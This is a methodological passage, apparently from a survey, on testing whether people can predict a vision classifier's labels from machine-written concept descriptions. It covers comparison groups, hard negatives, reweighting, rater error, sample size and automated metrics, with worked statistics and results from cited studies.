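Hard negatives make the same task much more difficult. Laina and colleagues took them from the cluster whose average features were closest to the target cluster's. Agreement then fell to between 55% and 75%, even though people had ten examples to go by. Much of this drop occurs because there are three times as many clusters as ImageNet categories, so the nearest cluster often shows a very similar concept or even the same one, and people have no sensible basis for choosing. Laina and colleagues therefore warn against using the hard-negative score alone to judge whether a cluster is coherent.

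They report no results for descriptions with hard negatives, in the main paper or the appendix. Some captions would surely do no better than chance, because two neighbouring clusters can share a caption. Others might do better, since the captions did distinguish portraits of snow leopards from full-body views, and beach volleyball from indoor volleyball. Tests with random images don't show how often machine-written descriptions are that precise.

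### What each comparison group isolates

Agreement among people who read the machine's description means little until other people have labelled the same images with something else, or with nothing. Five comparison groups are useful:

| What the group receives | What comparing it with the machine-description group measures |
|---|---|
| No description | Everything the description adds to guessing and to people's own habits of sorting images |
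| A description from another task | What the content adds, beyond having some sentence to apply |
| The support images only | What people gain or lose by reading words instead of seeing examples |
| A description written by a person | Whether the machine's wording is at fault, or the concept is hard to put into words |
| The true rule | Whether people learn anything about the model beyond the concept |

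**No description.** This group is needed because people often choose the same label as a model without any help, so their agreement can't be assumed to be 50%, even in a two-way choice. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) showed people images made to fool a classifier, along with the labels of all 48 images in the set, and asked them to choose the best label for each. It found that 88% of participants picked the machine's label more often than chance. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used images generated from pairs of models that classify them in opposite ways. Its 60 participants, who also had no description, matched the labels of 17 other vision models 67.3% of the time on average, so a description that produced 67% agreement on those images would have added nothing.

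Some tasks make the no-description group nearly redundant. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) has people predict an AI's decisions in a task where neither domain knowledge nor visual intuition can help, so anyone who beats chance must have learned something about the decision rule. ShapeWorld's spatial relations are close to meeting this condition, because nothing about a red ellipse suggests which of many possible rules applies. The group is still needed for photographs of birds, where knowledge or intuition may help people classify the images without a description.

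One comparison group can classify the images using a description written for another task. Having a description to apply may make people look at each image more carefully, and it gives them a reason to say no. A mismatched description does both without providing any relevant content. *ImageSet2Text* (2025), a study of descriptions for sets of images, used three kinds of control descriptions in its rating experiment: well written but wrong (such as one about dogs for pictures of cars), right but vague, and accurate but clumsy. A classification test could use the same three. The vague ones are especially informative because they show how much agreement a description can get just by naming the general subject.

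Mismatched descriptions seldom fit any of the test images, so people will answer no almost every time. If the model also rejects most images, raw agreement will be misleadingly high, so this comparison needs separate agreement figures for the images the model accepts and the images it rejects.

The group that sees only the support images needs exactly the images that the model received. If this group agrees with the model more than the description group does, a post-hoc description has lost information. The same result is harder to interpret for a language bottleneck, because the classifier also had only the description. People who see the images may simply classify more accurately, and so agree with the classifier wherever it is correct.

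Agreement in this group can be high to begin with. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) compares the predictions of a model whose hypotheses are written in words with those of people who learned the same concepts from examples. The model's predictions generally aligned well with people's. A description from a model like this could be perfectly accurate and still add little to what people learn from the examples.

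Whether people see the model's labels also matters. *ConSim* (2025) divides a simulation experiment into three phases: an introduction that may include an explanation of the whole model, a learning phase with examples and the model's predictions, and an evaluation phase on new examples without the predictions. People can learn about the model's mistakes from the learning phase, but not from the support images. A test of descriptions alone should leave out the learning phase or give it to every group.

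Laina and colleagues included **descriptions written by people** because a low score may mean either that the machine's description is bad or that the cluster has nothing in common that words can capture. If people do badly with both kinds of description but well with examples, the concept is probably hard to put into words. The writers should work from the support images, as the model did, and not from the true rule. People who solve Bongard problems from the drawings write descriptions this way. *Bongard in Wonderland* (2024) recruited 30 such people online and paid bonuses for correct solutions.

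Machine-written descriptions can score higher than human-written ones, as the MoCo figures show. Human wording also may not be the best wording for a model. *Verbalized Representation Learning for Interpretable Few-Shot Generalization* (2024) reports that a few-shot classifier did 20 percentage points better with attributes its method wrote than with attributes from human annotators.

The ShapeWorld classifier of Andreas and colleagues is 70% accurate, so people who applied the true rule perfectly would agree with it on 70% of images. If people given its inferred descriptions agreed with it on 75%, they would have to be repeating some of its mistakes, and the descriptions would convey something about the model that the true rule does not.

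People make errors even when they are given the true rule, and this group measures how many. On 20 ordinary ImageNet categories, Laina and colleagues found that people chose the right image 99.0% of the time when shown ten examples, but 95.6% when given the category's name. The names included "admiral" and "monarch", which are both butterflies in ImageNet, so a correct name could mislead people.

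Models also make errors when given the true rule. Langenfeld and colleagues gave two vision-language models from 2024 and 2025 the true rule of each Bongard problem and five pairs of example drawings. GPT-4o labelled 77.5% of the held-out drawings correctly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 83.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 93.1% on problems about size to 70.0% on spatial ones, so a true-rule group is a fair comparison only if it works on the same concepts as the other groups.

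### Separating the concept from one source's version of it

A description from another task is a weak control because it differs from the description being tested in many ways. A different description of the same concept, from another classifier or another person, is a much closer match. An experiment without any machine-written text illustrates this best.

Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, recruited 224 people and paired them. One person, the teacher, learned an invented species by clicking on 50 pictures of creatures to see which belonged to it. The teacher then explained the species in an online chat to the other person, the student, who had seen none of the pictures. Both then separately labelled the same 50 new creatures, without access to the chat. The 50 concepts ranged from a single feature, such as bugs without wings, to combinations,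 such as flowers with purple petals or thorns, and more complex rules.

Students were only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers, with a 95% credible interval of 2.7 to 8.2. For a description test, though, the more relevant result is how often the two gave the same label. Chopra and colleagues counted the creatures on which each student differed from the teacher. They then shuffled the pairs in two ways and counted again:

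| Whose answers they compared | Average differences out of 50 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A student and their own teacher | 11.1 | 78% |
| A student and a teacher of the same concept | 13.53 | 73% |
| A student and any teacher | 19.9 | 60% |

Students agree with their own teacher about 18 points more than with a teacher picked at random. Roughly 13 of those points come from having learned the same concept, and only 5 from that particular teacher. Those 5 points correspond to learning about one specific model. The effect is small but real, since the 95% interval for the same-concept shuffle runs from 13.18 to 13.91 differences and excludes 11.1. Chopra and colleagues conclude that language conveyed the concept as the teacher understood it, even when the teacher had learned the wrong thing.

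The 60% in the last row reflects the kind of chance agreement that kappa corrects for. Chopra and colleagues also allowed for chance when they judged accuracy on each concept. They defined chance as the accuracy of someone who guesses "yes" at the true rate, which is 68% for a concept that fits a fifth of the creatures.

The shuffle needs no extra participants. If several classifiers each describe the same concept, and people label the same images using each description, researchers can compare each person's labels with those of the classifier that wrote their description, and then with those of the other classifiers. The difference shows how much of the agreement is specific to one classifier. The shuffle is the human version of Mayne and colleagues' swap of explanations between language models, where most of the gain also remained.

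A machine-written description will probably do worse than a teacher did here, because students could ask what a word meant and a person given a fixed description can't. The chats contained 1,751 concept-related messages that followed up on earlier ones, compared with 1,012 that teachers offered unprompted. Asking would have helped when one teacher described wingless bugs as "like a worm", or when another explained purple petals or thorns without using the word "thorns".

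### The same people twice, or different people

The simplest way to get a no-description baseline is to have each person label the images first without the description and then with it. Hong and Roth used this order for language models' explanations. *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words* (Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter, 2023) used it for medical images and shows both its appeal and its problems.

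Simple classifiers were trained to tell benign from malignant skin lesions and breast masses. Each classifier works on image features from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space, so the classifier can be approximated by a weighted sum of words. The method found the words that aligned best with each diagnosis from a list of 14 general adjectives, such as "smooth" and "asymmetric". For skin lesions, "low contrast" and "coarse" aligned with malignant, and "smooth" and "round" with benign.

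Twelve people without a medical background then labelled 50 skin images, half of them malignant, with no feedback. They labelled the set again after reading the top three words for each diagnosis. Their average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 62.0%, and nine of the twelve improved. The 95% interval for the gain is wide, from 0.6 to 19.1 points. Eleven people did the same for breast masses and stayed near chance, with 48.4% before reading the words and 52.4% after. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the task was too hard and the images too poor. The classifier was also less accurate on the breast images, at 64.4% against 76.5% for skin.

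These figures show how often people matched the true diagnosis, not how often they matched the classifier. If the classifier was right on 76.5% of the 50 skin images and people on 62.0%, their answers could have matched on anywhere from 38.5% to 85.5% of the images, or about 56% if their errors were unrelated. The cosine similarity between the classifier's weights and the weighted sum of words was only 0.10, where 1 would be a perfect match, so people can evidently get better at a task with words that capture little of the model.

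Because everyone saw the words second, practice could explain some of the improvement. Agarwal and colleagues checked this by splitting each session in half. Accuracy fell from 52.7% to 51.7% within the first session and rose from 60.7% to 63.3% within the second. Most of the change came between sessions, when people received the words, so practice is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But people may also have tried harder once they had instructions, or noticed more the second time they saw an image.

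Giving a control group irrelevant words before its second session could settle this. The words for breast masses would have been partly relevant, because "round" indicated a benign case in both tasks. Researchers who borrow a description from another task should first check what the two tasks have in common.

Assigning people to the different groups at random is safer, because nobody then labels the same images twice. This needs more participants, since differences between people no longer cancel out. A rotation partly offsets this by having everyone contribute to every condition without seeing any concept twice. With five concepts and five conditions, each person can do every condition once, each time with a different concept, and the pairing of concepts with conditions changes from person to person.

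How many images a person sees per concept also matters. Chopra and colleagues showed all 50 creatures in one grid, which lets people compare them and revise their idea of the rule. A bottleneck classifier cannot do this because it labels each image on its own. The daily limit in the study by Laina and colleagues prevents people from comparing and revising in this way, but it required recruiting thousands of people. A reasonable compromise is to show a modest number of images one at a time, without giving feedback or letting people return to earlier images.

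### Random images, hard negatives and model errors

Before recruiting participants, researchers should run the classifier on a large pool of new images and save its labels. They can then choose test images by true label, by the classifier's label, or by difficulty, without knowing how people will respond.

A random sample from the pool gives the most direct estimate of how often people would agree with the classifier in ordinary use. If a concept is rare, however, most of the sampled images are obvious non-members that people could classify correctly with almost any description, so they add little to the test. For rare concepts, Chopra and colleagues first picked six creatures that belonged and then added 44 at random. For a rule that fits one creature in eight, this gives about 11 or 12 members out of 50, compared with about six in a purely random sample.

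Hard negatives show whether people can find the edge of the concept from the description. There is more than one way to choose them:

- By image features, as Laina and colleagues did. If the features come from the classifier under test, the hard negatives will tend to be images that it also confuses. Features from an unrelated network avoid this.
- By the true rule. For "a red ellipse is to the right of an ellipse", good near misses have the red ellipse on the left, or a red cross in its place. Each checks one part of the rule.
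- By the description. If the classifier inferred "a red shape is to the right of a red semicircle", an image with a blue semicircle shows whether people and the classifier both take the second "red" seriously. Images edited so that two candidate rules give them different labels are a more controlled version of this.

The test also needs unusual members of the concept. If every odd-looking image is a non-member, people can do well by rejecting whatever looks odd.

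Researchers need to sample a model's errors deliberately because a good classifier makes few. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a before-and-after test with 20 texts from each of two datasets, chosen so that every method was 80% to 90% accurate on them. That is a sensible way to keep the methods comparable, but it leaves only two to four errors per method in each set, too few to show whether the explanations helped people predict mistakes.

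Splitting the sample evenly between cases the classifier got right and cases it got wrong makes such failures visible. On the film reviews that Poché and colleagues balanced this way, language models standing in for people matched the true label more than 90% of the time with some prompts, but matched the classifier's label only 45% to 53% of the time. On an ordinary sample from an accurate classifier, the same models would have appeared to predict the classifier's labels well.

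Images that a model gets wrong are often hard for people too. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (2020) divided 344 images by whether a network had classified them correctly. People were less accurate on the images the network got wrong, and their answers varied more. The no-description group therefore has to label the same misclassified images as the group with descriptions, not just the same number of them.

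### Reweighting the results

A test with many hard images and model errors makes agreement look lower than it would be in ordinary use. Reweighting corrects for this. The researchers divide the pool into groups, called strata, and calculate agreement in each. They then average these figures according to how common each stratum is in the pool:

agreement in the pool = W₁a₁ + W₂a₂ + … + Wₙaₙ

W is a stratum's share of the pool and a is the agreement on the test images from it. In an invented example, the pool has 10,000 images, 1,000 of which belong to the concept. People label 50 images from each of four strata:

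| Stratum | Images in the pool | Share of the pool | Agreement on 50 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the concept, model says yes | 700 | 7% | 90% |
| In the concept, model says no | 300 | 3% | 20% |
| Outside the concept, model says yes | 900 | 9% | 30% |
| Outside the concept, model says no | 8,100 | 81% | 96% |

Over the 200 test images, people agree with the model 59% of the time. Reweighted, the figure is

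0.07 × 0.90 + 0.03 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.30 + 0.81 × 0.96 = 0.874

or about 87%. Both numbers are correct. The first applies to a test in which half of the images are model errors, and the second to images as they come. The model is wrong on 12% of the pool, so a random sample of 200 images would have contained only about 24 errors instead of 100.

The 87% should be compared with a baseline that uses the same weights. A person who rejected every image would agree with this model on 84% of the pool, so by that standard the description adds just over three points. It is more informative to report agreement separately for each of the model's labels. After reweighting, people agree with the model on 93% of the images it rejects but on only 56% of those it accepts. The same weights apply to people's accuracy, kappa and every comparison group.

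Only the two error strata count toward agreement on the model's errors. False acceptances are three times as common as false rejections in the pool, so the reweighted agreement is (3 × 30% + 1 × 20%) / 4 = 27.5%, rather than the raw average of 25%.

Hard negatives can also be a stratum if their share of the pool is known. For instance, researchers might define them as the 5% of non-members closest to the concept and sample the other 95% separately. Near misses that someone drew or picked by hand, and images generated to make two models disagree, have no known share of the pool. Results on these images belong in a separate row, outside the weighted average.

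Even when the share of hard negatives is known, reweighting can hide the difficulty they were meant to reveal. For SeLa's clusters with purity between 0.7 and 0.8, people given ten examples scored 98.0% against random images and 65.3% against images from the nearest cluster. The nearest cluster is only one of 2,999 others, so if all are about the same size, the reweighted score is still 98.0%. That score is right for someone who wants to sort a random collection of photographs, but 65.3% is the relevant figure for judging whether people have understood what separates two similar groups.

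Reweighting also cannot correct for any effect the mix of test images has on people's answers. In the invented example, the model accepts half of the test images but only 16% of the pool. People who notice how many images seem to fit may become stricter or more lenient than they would be in ordinary use. Telling every group the same thing about how common "yes" answers are at least keeps the comparison between groups fair. To check whether the reweighted estimate is close to what happens in practice, a separate set of people can label a small random sample using the same description.

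## Collecting answers: rater error, aggregation and sample size

Some of the disagreement between people and a classifier comes from slips, such as overlooking a small shape or clicking the wrong button. Slips lower agreement however good the description is, so researchers need to know how common they are and collect enough answers to average them out. Studies of a related task have measured this. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested short descriptions of single neurons in image classifiers. A neuron outputs a number, its activation, for every image, and a description such as "lizard" should match the images that make that number high. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, marked the images that contained the described concept. The researchers calculated how closely the workers' marks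 correlated with the activations.

### Why the strongest-activating images are not enough

Many earlier studies showed people only the images that activated a neuron most strongly and asked whether the description fitted them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that this measures recall alone:

recall = active images that fit the description / all active images

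The example has pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that is active only for the three pets. The table also gives precision, the share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron, and intersection over union, the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron divided by the number that do at least one of the two.

| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
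|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The description "animal" gets perfect recall because the bear, the monkey and the flamingo are left out. A test of a few-shot classifier has the same fault if it uses only images that the classifier accepted. People given the description "a picture" would say yes to every image and so always agree with the classifier.

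Correlation over the whole image collection penalises descriptions that are too broad as well as those that are too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests 18 scores by deleting half of the correct concept labels and, separately, by adding wrong ones. A sound score should change in both cases. Five scores pass, including correlation and intersection over union. Plain accuracy, which equals raw agreement when the neuron's output is also yes or no, fails. If a concept fits 1% of the images, deleting half of its labels changes accuracy by only half a percentage point.

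### Choosing the images by importance sampling

The neuron study used images from the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 photographs, about 50 for each category. If a description fits only one category, a random sample of 90 images would contain no fitting image about nine times out of ten. Having three workers label the whole set would cost about $600 per description.

Oikarinen and colleagues instead sampled the images that matter most to the correlation. The correlation is an average over all images:

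ρ = average of ā_i · c̄_i

Here ā_i is the neuron's activation on image i and c̄_i is the human label, both standardised by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. An image contributes a lot if both numbers are far from zero, and the estimate is most precise when the chance of drawing an image is proportional to the size of its contribution.

The activations are available for every image, because running the network costs almost nothing, but the human labels do not exist yet. A model called SigLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, supplies a rough guess ĉ_i in their place. The probability of drawing image i is then

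q_i ∝ | ā_i · ĉ_i + 0.001 |

The small constant gives the remaining images some chance of selection. After people have labelled the sample, each image gets a weight that undoes the uneven selection:

estimated ρ = (1/n) × sum over sampled images of (p_i / q_i) · ā_i · c̄_i

In this formula, n is the number of sampled images and p_i is the probability of drawing image i under uniform sampling, 1/50,000. An image that was ten times as likely to be drawn as it would be under uniform sampling gets a tenth of the weight. The mean and standard deviation of the human labels must use the same weights.

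A bad guess from SigLIP makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the study, limits the noise by drawing a fifth of the sample uniformly, so that no image can count more than five times as much as it would in a uniform sample. The supplement reports that with 180 images, when SigLIP could hardly recognise a concept, the estimated correlation was off by 26.8% on average, compared with 27.1% for uniform sampling. When SigLIP recognised the concept almost perfectly, the average error was 8.9%, compared with 67.7% for uniform sampling.

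### Combining several people's answers

Even a modest error rate swamps a rare concept. If workers err on 13% of images and 50 of the 50,000 fit the description, they will mark about 44 images correctly and about 6,500 wrongly. Asking several people about each image helps, and a majority vote is the simplest way to combine their answers. Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is present, given that y of m people said yes:

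P(present | answers) = L₁π / ( L₁π + L₀(1 − π) )

L₁ = (1 − η)^y · η^(m − y)

L₀ = η^y · (1 − η)^(m − y)

L₁ is the probability of these answers if the concept is present, and L₀ is their probability if it is absent. The error rate is η, and π is the prior probability, before anyone has answered, that the concept is present.

Suppose η is 13% and two people both say yes. With a prior of 1%, the posterior is 31%, because the concept is so rare that two mistakes are a serious possibility. With a prior of 50%, the posterior is 98%. If one says yes and the other says no, L₁ equals L₀, so the posterior equals the prior.

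The researchers tried a fixed prior of 1% for every image and a separate prior for each image, taken from SigLIP. The SigLIP prior reached a given accuracy at about a fifth of the cost of the alternatives. With the fixed prior, Bayes' rule did about as well as a majority vote, so the saving came mainly from SigLIP's information about the images.

The revision changed most of the headline figures:

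| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Rater error | 13% | about 23% |
| Saving from importance sampling | about 30-fold | about 13-fold |
| Saving from aggregation | about 5-fold | about 3-fold |
| Combined saving | about 150-fold | about 40-fold |
| Images per description | 90 | 180 |
| Raters per image | 2 | 3 |
| Cost per description | $0.72 | $2.16 |

The 13% error rate came from five neurons with clear concepts. The 23% came from the revision, in which nine people labelled each of 600 images for each of ten neurons. The larger sample makes 23% the better estimate for Mechanical Turk, but neither figure is a general rate of human error. An answer counts as an error in both whenever it differs from ImageNet's label, and the supplement acknowledges that some of those labels are wrong or ambiguous.

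### What changes for a yes/no prediction

Replacing the neuron's activation with a classifier's label lets researchers calculate agreement and Cohen's kappa directly. It also requires changes to several parts of the method.

A simulatability test should not use the SigLIP prior, because the test measures what people do with a description and the prior mixes a model's judgments with theirs. The prior is reasonable when the aim is to find out whether a concept is really in an image. According to the supplement, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as the hybrid method with 100 human ratings per description, or as people alone with 800. Most of the result of a small hybrid study could therefore come from SigLIP, even though the study looks like a human test.

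A fixed prior also affects yes/no labels more than correlations, which it hardly changes because standardising removes differences of scale. A yes/no label needs a cut-off, usually 50%, so in the example with a 1% prior the label would be no even though both people said yes. With a prior of 50%, an odd number of raters and one shared error rate, Bayes' rule gives the same label as a majority vote. The vote is simpler, and using three raters rather than two avoids ties.

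The saving from importance sampling shrinks as well. For overall agreement, the best way to divide a fixed number of images among strata is in proportion to

W × √( a(1 − a) )

where W is a stratum's share of the pool and a is the expected agreement in it. In the previous section's invented pool of 10,000 images, this puts about 136 of 200 test images in the largest stratum, the non-members that the model rejects. The 95% margin of error is then about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for a random sample. That is worth about twice as many images, a long way from a 13-fold or 30-fold saving. This split also includes only about 46 model errors, fewer than half as many as an equal split, so it is a poor choice for a test that is mainly about agreement on errors.

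The question shown to raters also has to change. The Mechanical Turk page showed 15 images and asked workers to select all those containing, for instance, a ground beetle, so an image that a worker skipped looks the same as one they rejected. A yes/no test should require an answer for every image. It should also ask whether the image fits the whole description, because a picture can contain both shapes in "a red shape is to the right of a red semicircle" but have them the wrong way round.

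### The noise ceiling

Suppose that people understand a description perfectly and that it predicts the model's label on every image. If they still make independent slips on 13% of images, one person will agree with the model 87% of the time. That is the noise ceiling. A majority of three is right if all three people are right or exactly two are:

0.87³ + 3 × 0.87² × 0.13 = 0.954

The ceiling therefore rises to about 95.4%. It is much lower at the revised error rate:

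| Error rate | One rater | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 87.0% | 95.4% | 98.2% |
| 23% | 77.0% | 86.6% | 91.6% |

If slips are equally likely on all images, researchers can estimate what a single person's agreement would have been without them:

agreement without slips = (observed agreement − η) / (1 − 2η)

After correction for rater error, an observed 75% becomes 84% if the error rate is 13% and 96% if it is 23%. A result of 84% suggests that the description misses a good deal of the model's behaviour, while 96% suggests that it captures nearly all of it. Researchers therefore need to measure the error rate on their own task. They can get it from the comparison group that receives the true rule, most cleanly on synthetic pictures. They should report the corrected figure alongside the observed one.

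Slips also shrink the measured gain over people who see no description. If both groups slip at the same rate η, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − 2η. A true gain of 20 points would appear as about 15 points at 13% error and 11 points at 23%.

The majority figures hold only if people make their mistakes independently, which they don't when they share a misreading. Suppose a classifier accepts any picture in which the circle is further right than the square, but people take "to the right of" to mean "directly beside" and so reject pictures in which the circle is also much higher. If these pictures make up 10% of the test images and ordinary slips add another 3 percentage points of error, each person is still wrong on 13% of images. But a majority of three is right on only about 90%, because voting corrects most of the slips but doesn't correct the shared misreading.

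Real raters also find some images harder than others. In the supplement, the researchers fit a model in which each image has its own error rate, drawn from a Beta(0.75, 2.5) distribution. The average is again 23%, but more than half of the images have an error rate below 20% and about an eighth have one above 50%. If that distribution is right, a majority of three raters would be correct on about 81% of images instead of 87%, and adding more raters would not raise this above about 88%. These estimates are only a rough guide, because combining the ratings with this model gave slightly worse results than assuming a single error rate, and the researchers are not certain why.

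Researchers test descriptions partly to find misreadings. If a third of people understand a word differently from the classifier, a majority vote may hide the difference completely. The main score should therefore be how often individual people agree with the classifier. The majority vote's agreement with the classifier should be reported too, to show how much of the disagreement was probably carelessness.

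### How many answers, and from how many concepts

For n independent answers with agreement a, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √( a(1 − a) / n )

With 75% agreement and 200 answers, the margin of error is 6 points if the answers are independent. Answers about the same concept usually are not, because a misleading description will lead people to disagree with the model on many of that concept's images. Ten such disagreements are weaker evidence about descriptions in general than ten disagreements on ten different concepts.

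The intraclass correlation, r, measures this clustering. It is 0 if agreement varies no more between concepts than chance would produce, and 1 if every answer about a concept comes out the same way. With b images per concept, the number of answers is worth only

effective n = n / ( 1 + (b − 1)r )

If r is 0.2 and there are 10 images per concept, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 200 answers are then worth about 71 independent ones, and the margin grows to 10 points. The table gives the same calculation for other designs, with one answer per image:

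| Concepts | Images per concept | Answers | Effective answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 71 | 10.0 points |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 83 | 9.3 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 111 | 8.1 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 143 | 7.1 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 6.0 points |

Doubling the number of concepts from 20 narrows the margin by almost a third, while doubling the number of images per concept barely narrows it. With only 20 concepts, even an unlimited number of images would leave a margin of about 8.5 points. The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and a pilot study with a few dozen concepts can provide a better estimate.

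Researchers who want to judge individual descriptions, for example to count those that mislead people, benefit from using more images per concept. With ten independent answers and 75% agreement, the margin of error is about 27 points, far too wide to tell a mediocre description from a good one. Raters also need time to read each new description, so collecting 200 answers takes longer with one image per concept than with several.

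Answers also cluster by person and by image, so they are not all independent. For example, one careless person may give fifty unreliable answers. A statistical model with separate terms for concepts, people and images can account for this clustering. If each concept has its own participants, a simpler option is to resample whole concepts with all their answers and recalculate the score each time. If the same people answer about many concepts, the resampling must cover people as well.

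Measuring a gain takes more data than measuring a single agreement score. If the scores of two independent groups each have a margin of error of 10 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 14. Using the same images for both groups and calculating the gain concept by concept reduces that margin, because a concept that is hard for one group is often hard for the other.

### Instructions, checks and choice of raters

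Instructions should explain how to apply a description without supplying a better one. For example, people need to know whether "a red shape" allows other red shapes in the picture, and whether "right" means the viewer's right. If the classifier's convention is unknown, it is better to leave the point open and record how people interpret it. Practice questions should use concepts that do not appear in the test.

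Raters also need a rule about looking things up. The Mechanical Turk page told workers to look up unfamiliar terms with a tool such as Google Image search. This makes sense when the task is to find out whether a beetle is present, but in a description test it leads raters to classify from example pictures rather than from the description. Researchers could give everyone the same short glossary instead.

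Some images can't be classified from the description alone, and some descriptions are useless, such as one in the supplement that read "Undetermined Selectivity". An "unclear" option records such cases, but letting it replace the answer inflates agreement. Suppose people mark 40 of 200 images as unclear and agree with the model on 136 of the other 160. That is 85% agreement, but it would have been about 78% if they had guessed on the 40. It is safer to require a yes or no every time and add a separate box for "the description doesn't settle this". Researchers can then check whether people disagree with the model mostly on the images they marked as unclear.

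Attention checks should use images and descriptions with an obvious answer, such as a plain blue circle with the description "a blue circle". With ten yes/no checks and a pass mark of eight, someone who clicks at random passes about 5% of the time, while someone with a 5% chance of error on each check passes about 99% of the time. The test images must never serve as checks. Excluding people who disagree with the model on those images would remove the people whom the description failed to inform, so agreement would rise even though the description was no better. Researchers should fix the exclusion rule before they collect any answers.

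Checks are necessary even when workers have good records. In the neuron studies, every worker was based in the United States and had more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, yet the revised error rate was 23%. The researchers estimated that a page of 15 images took about 15 seconds, or one second per image. That may be enough to recognise a lizard, but comparing the positions and colours of several shapes takes longer, and workers should be paid for the extra time.

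People also change over a session, even without feedback on their answers. They get faster or more tired. They can learn a concept from its test images, and they can also learn patterns across concepts, for instance that most descriptions involve two shapes or that many are unreliable. Giving each person a different random order spreads these effects evenly over concepts. Plotting agreement against position in the session shows how large the effects are. The first answer about each concept is the least affected by learning from its other images.

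Better raters may help more than additional ones. A birdwatcher, for example, can apply "a pale stripe above the eye" to a photograph more reliably than most people can. In the revised study's ten-neuron test, agreement among the Mechanical Turk workers was 0.395 on a version of kappa for several raters, compared with 0.774 among three of the paper's authors on samples for the same neurons. The authors knew the project well, so outside experts might not match them. According to the supplement, workers without specialist knowledge may also favour simple descriptions over accurate ones that use technical terms.

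Experts, however, share habits of their own. Several birdwatchers may recognise the species that a clumsy description was meant to convey, classify by that species instead of by the words, and so miss the classifier's errors. The raters should therefore resemble the people who will use the descriptions. If both specialists and non-specialists will use them, each group needs its own agreement score and noise ceiling.

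## Automated metrics and how closely they track people

Even with importance sampling and only two raters per image, Oikarinen and colleagues spent $720 to have a crowd score 1,000 descriptions. Researchers therefore often use a program instead of people, or use one to choose which methods to test with people. These programs compute very different things. A metric can assess faithfulness only if it checks descriptions against the classifier's own outputs.

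| What the metric computes | Does it score against the classifier's outputs? | What it shows about faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| How closely the description matches a reference description | No | Nothing |
| How accurately another model labels images with the description | Only if it counts matches with the classifier's labels, not the true ones | Whether the description predicts the outputs for that reader |
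| How well a model's guesses from the description correlate with a neuron's activations | Yes | Whether the description predicts the activations for that reader |
| How highly a language model rates the description | No | Nothing |
| How often a language model predicts the classifier's outputs | Yes | Whether the description helps, if there is a no-description baseline |

Hong and Roth treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is a person or a language model. By that definition, three of the five metrics can measure a kind of faithfulness. None of them measures causal faithfulness, because none tests whether changing the description changes the classifier's outputs.

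### Matching a reference description

The oldest automated scores count the words that two sentences share. One of them, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both sentences in the same order, with gaps allowed. This can give a wrong description a higher score than a correct one. In a trial from Andreas and colleagues' ShapeWorld classifier, the true rule was "a white ellipse is to the left of a green cross", and the model inferred "a green cross is to the right of a white ellipse", which means the same thing. Both sentences have 11 words, but the longest shared sequence has only 6, so the score is 6/11, or 0.55. The opposite rule, "a white ellipse is to the right of a green cross", shares 10 words in order with the true one and scores 0.91.

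Scores that compare sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) rely less on exact wording. But even a perfect comparison of meaning would only show whether the description states the right concept. The score would stay the same if the classifier were replaced with one that labels images at random. Because such scores have known weaknesses, Laina and colleagues did not compare their machine-written descriptions with human-written ones. They tested whether the descriptions helped people classify images.

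### Letting another model apply the description

Laina and colleagues also devised an automated substitute for their human test. It enters a cluster's description into an image search engine, takes the first ten pictures, and runs them through SeLa, the network that formed the clusters. If the description is good, SeLa should assign the pictures to the original cluster.

In a version resembling the human task, they paired each retrieved picture with one retrieved for another cluster and checked whether SeLa gave the first picture a higher probability of belonging to the target cluster. The table shows the results for all 3,000 clusters, including two baselines that search with an image instead of words.

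| Search query | Correct in pairs | Correct cluster out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A random image from the cluster | 82.5% | 4.8% |
| The cluster's most representative image | 86.0% | 4.1% |
| Caption chosen by word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| Caption chosen by meaning | 91.2% | 7.9% |

The 91.2% looks much less impressive beside the 7.9%, although 7.9% is still far above the 0.03% expected from guessing. The two columns also rank the image queries differently. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because the 3,000 clusters have only 2,136 distinct captions. If the same caption always retrieves the same pictures, each picture can be right for only one of the clusters with that caption, so even a perfect system would reach only about 71%.

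Accuracy on pairs equals the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. That area is not among the five scores that passed both sanity checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* by Oikarinen and colleagues. For a cluster of goldfinches, the description "a bird" would retrieve all kinds of birds, and SeLa would probably score nearly all of them as more like a goldfinch than a random picture of a car or a volleyball match. A far too broad description would therefore lose little accuracy.

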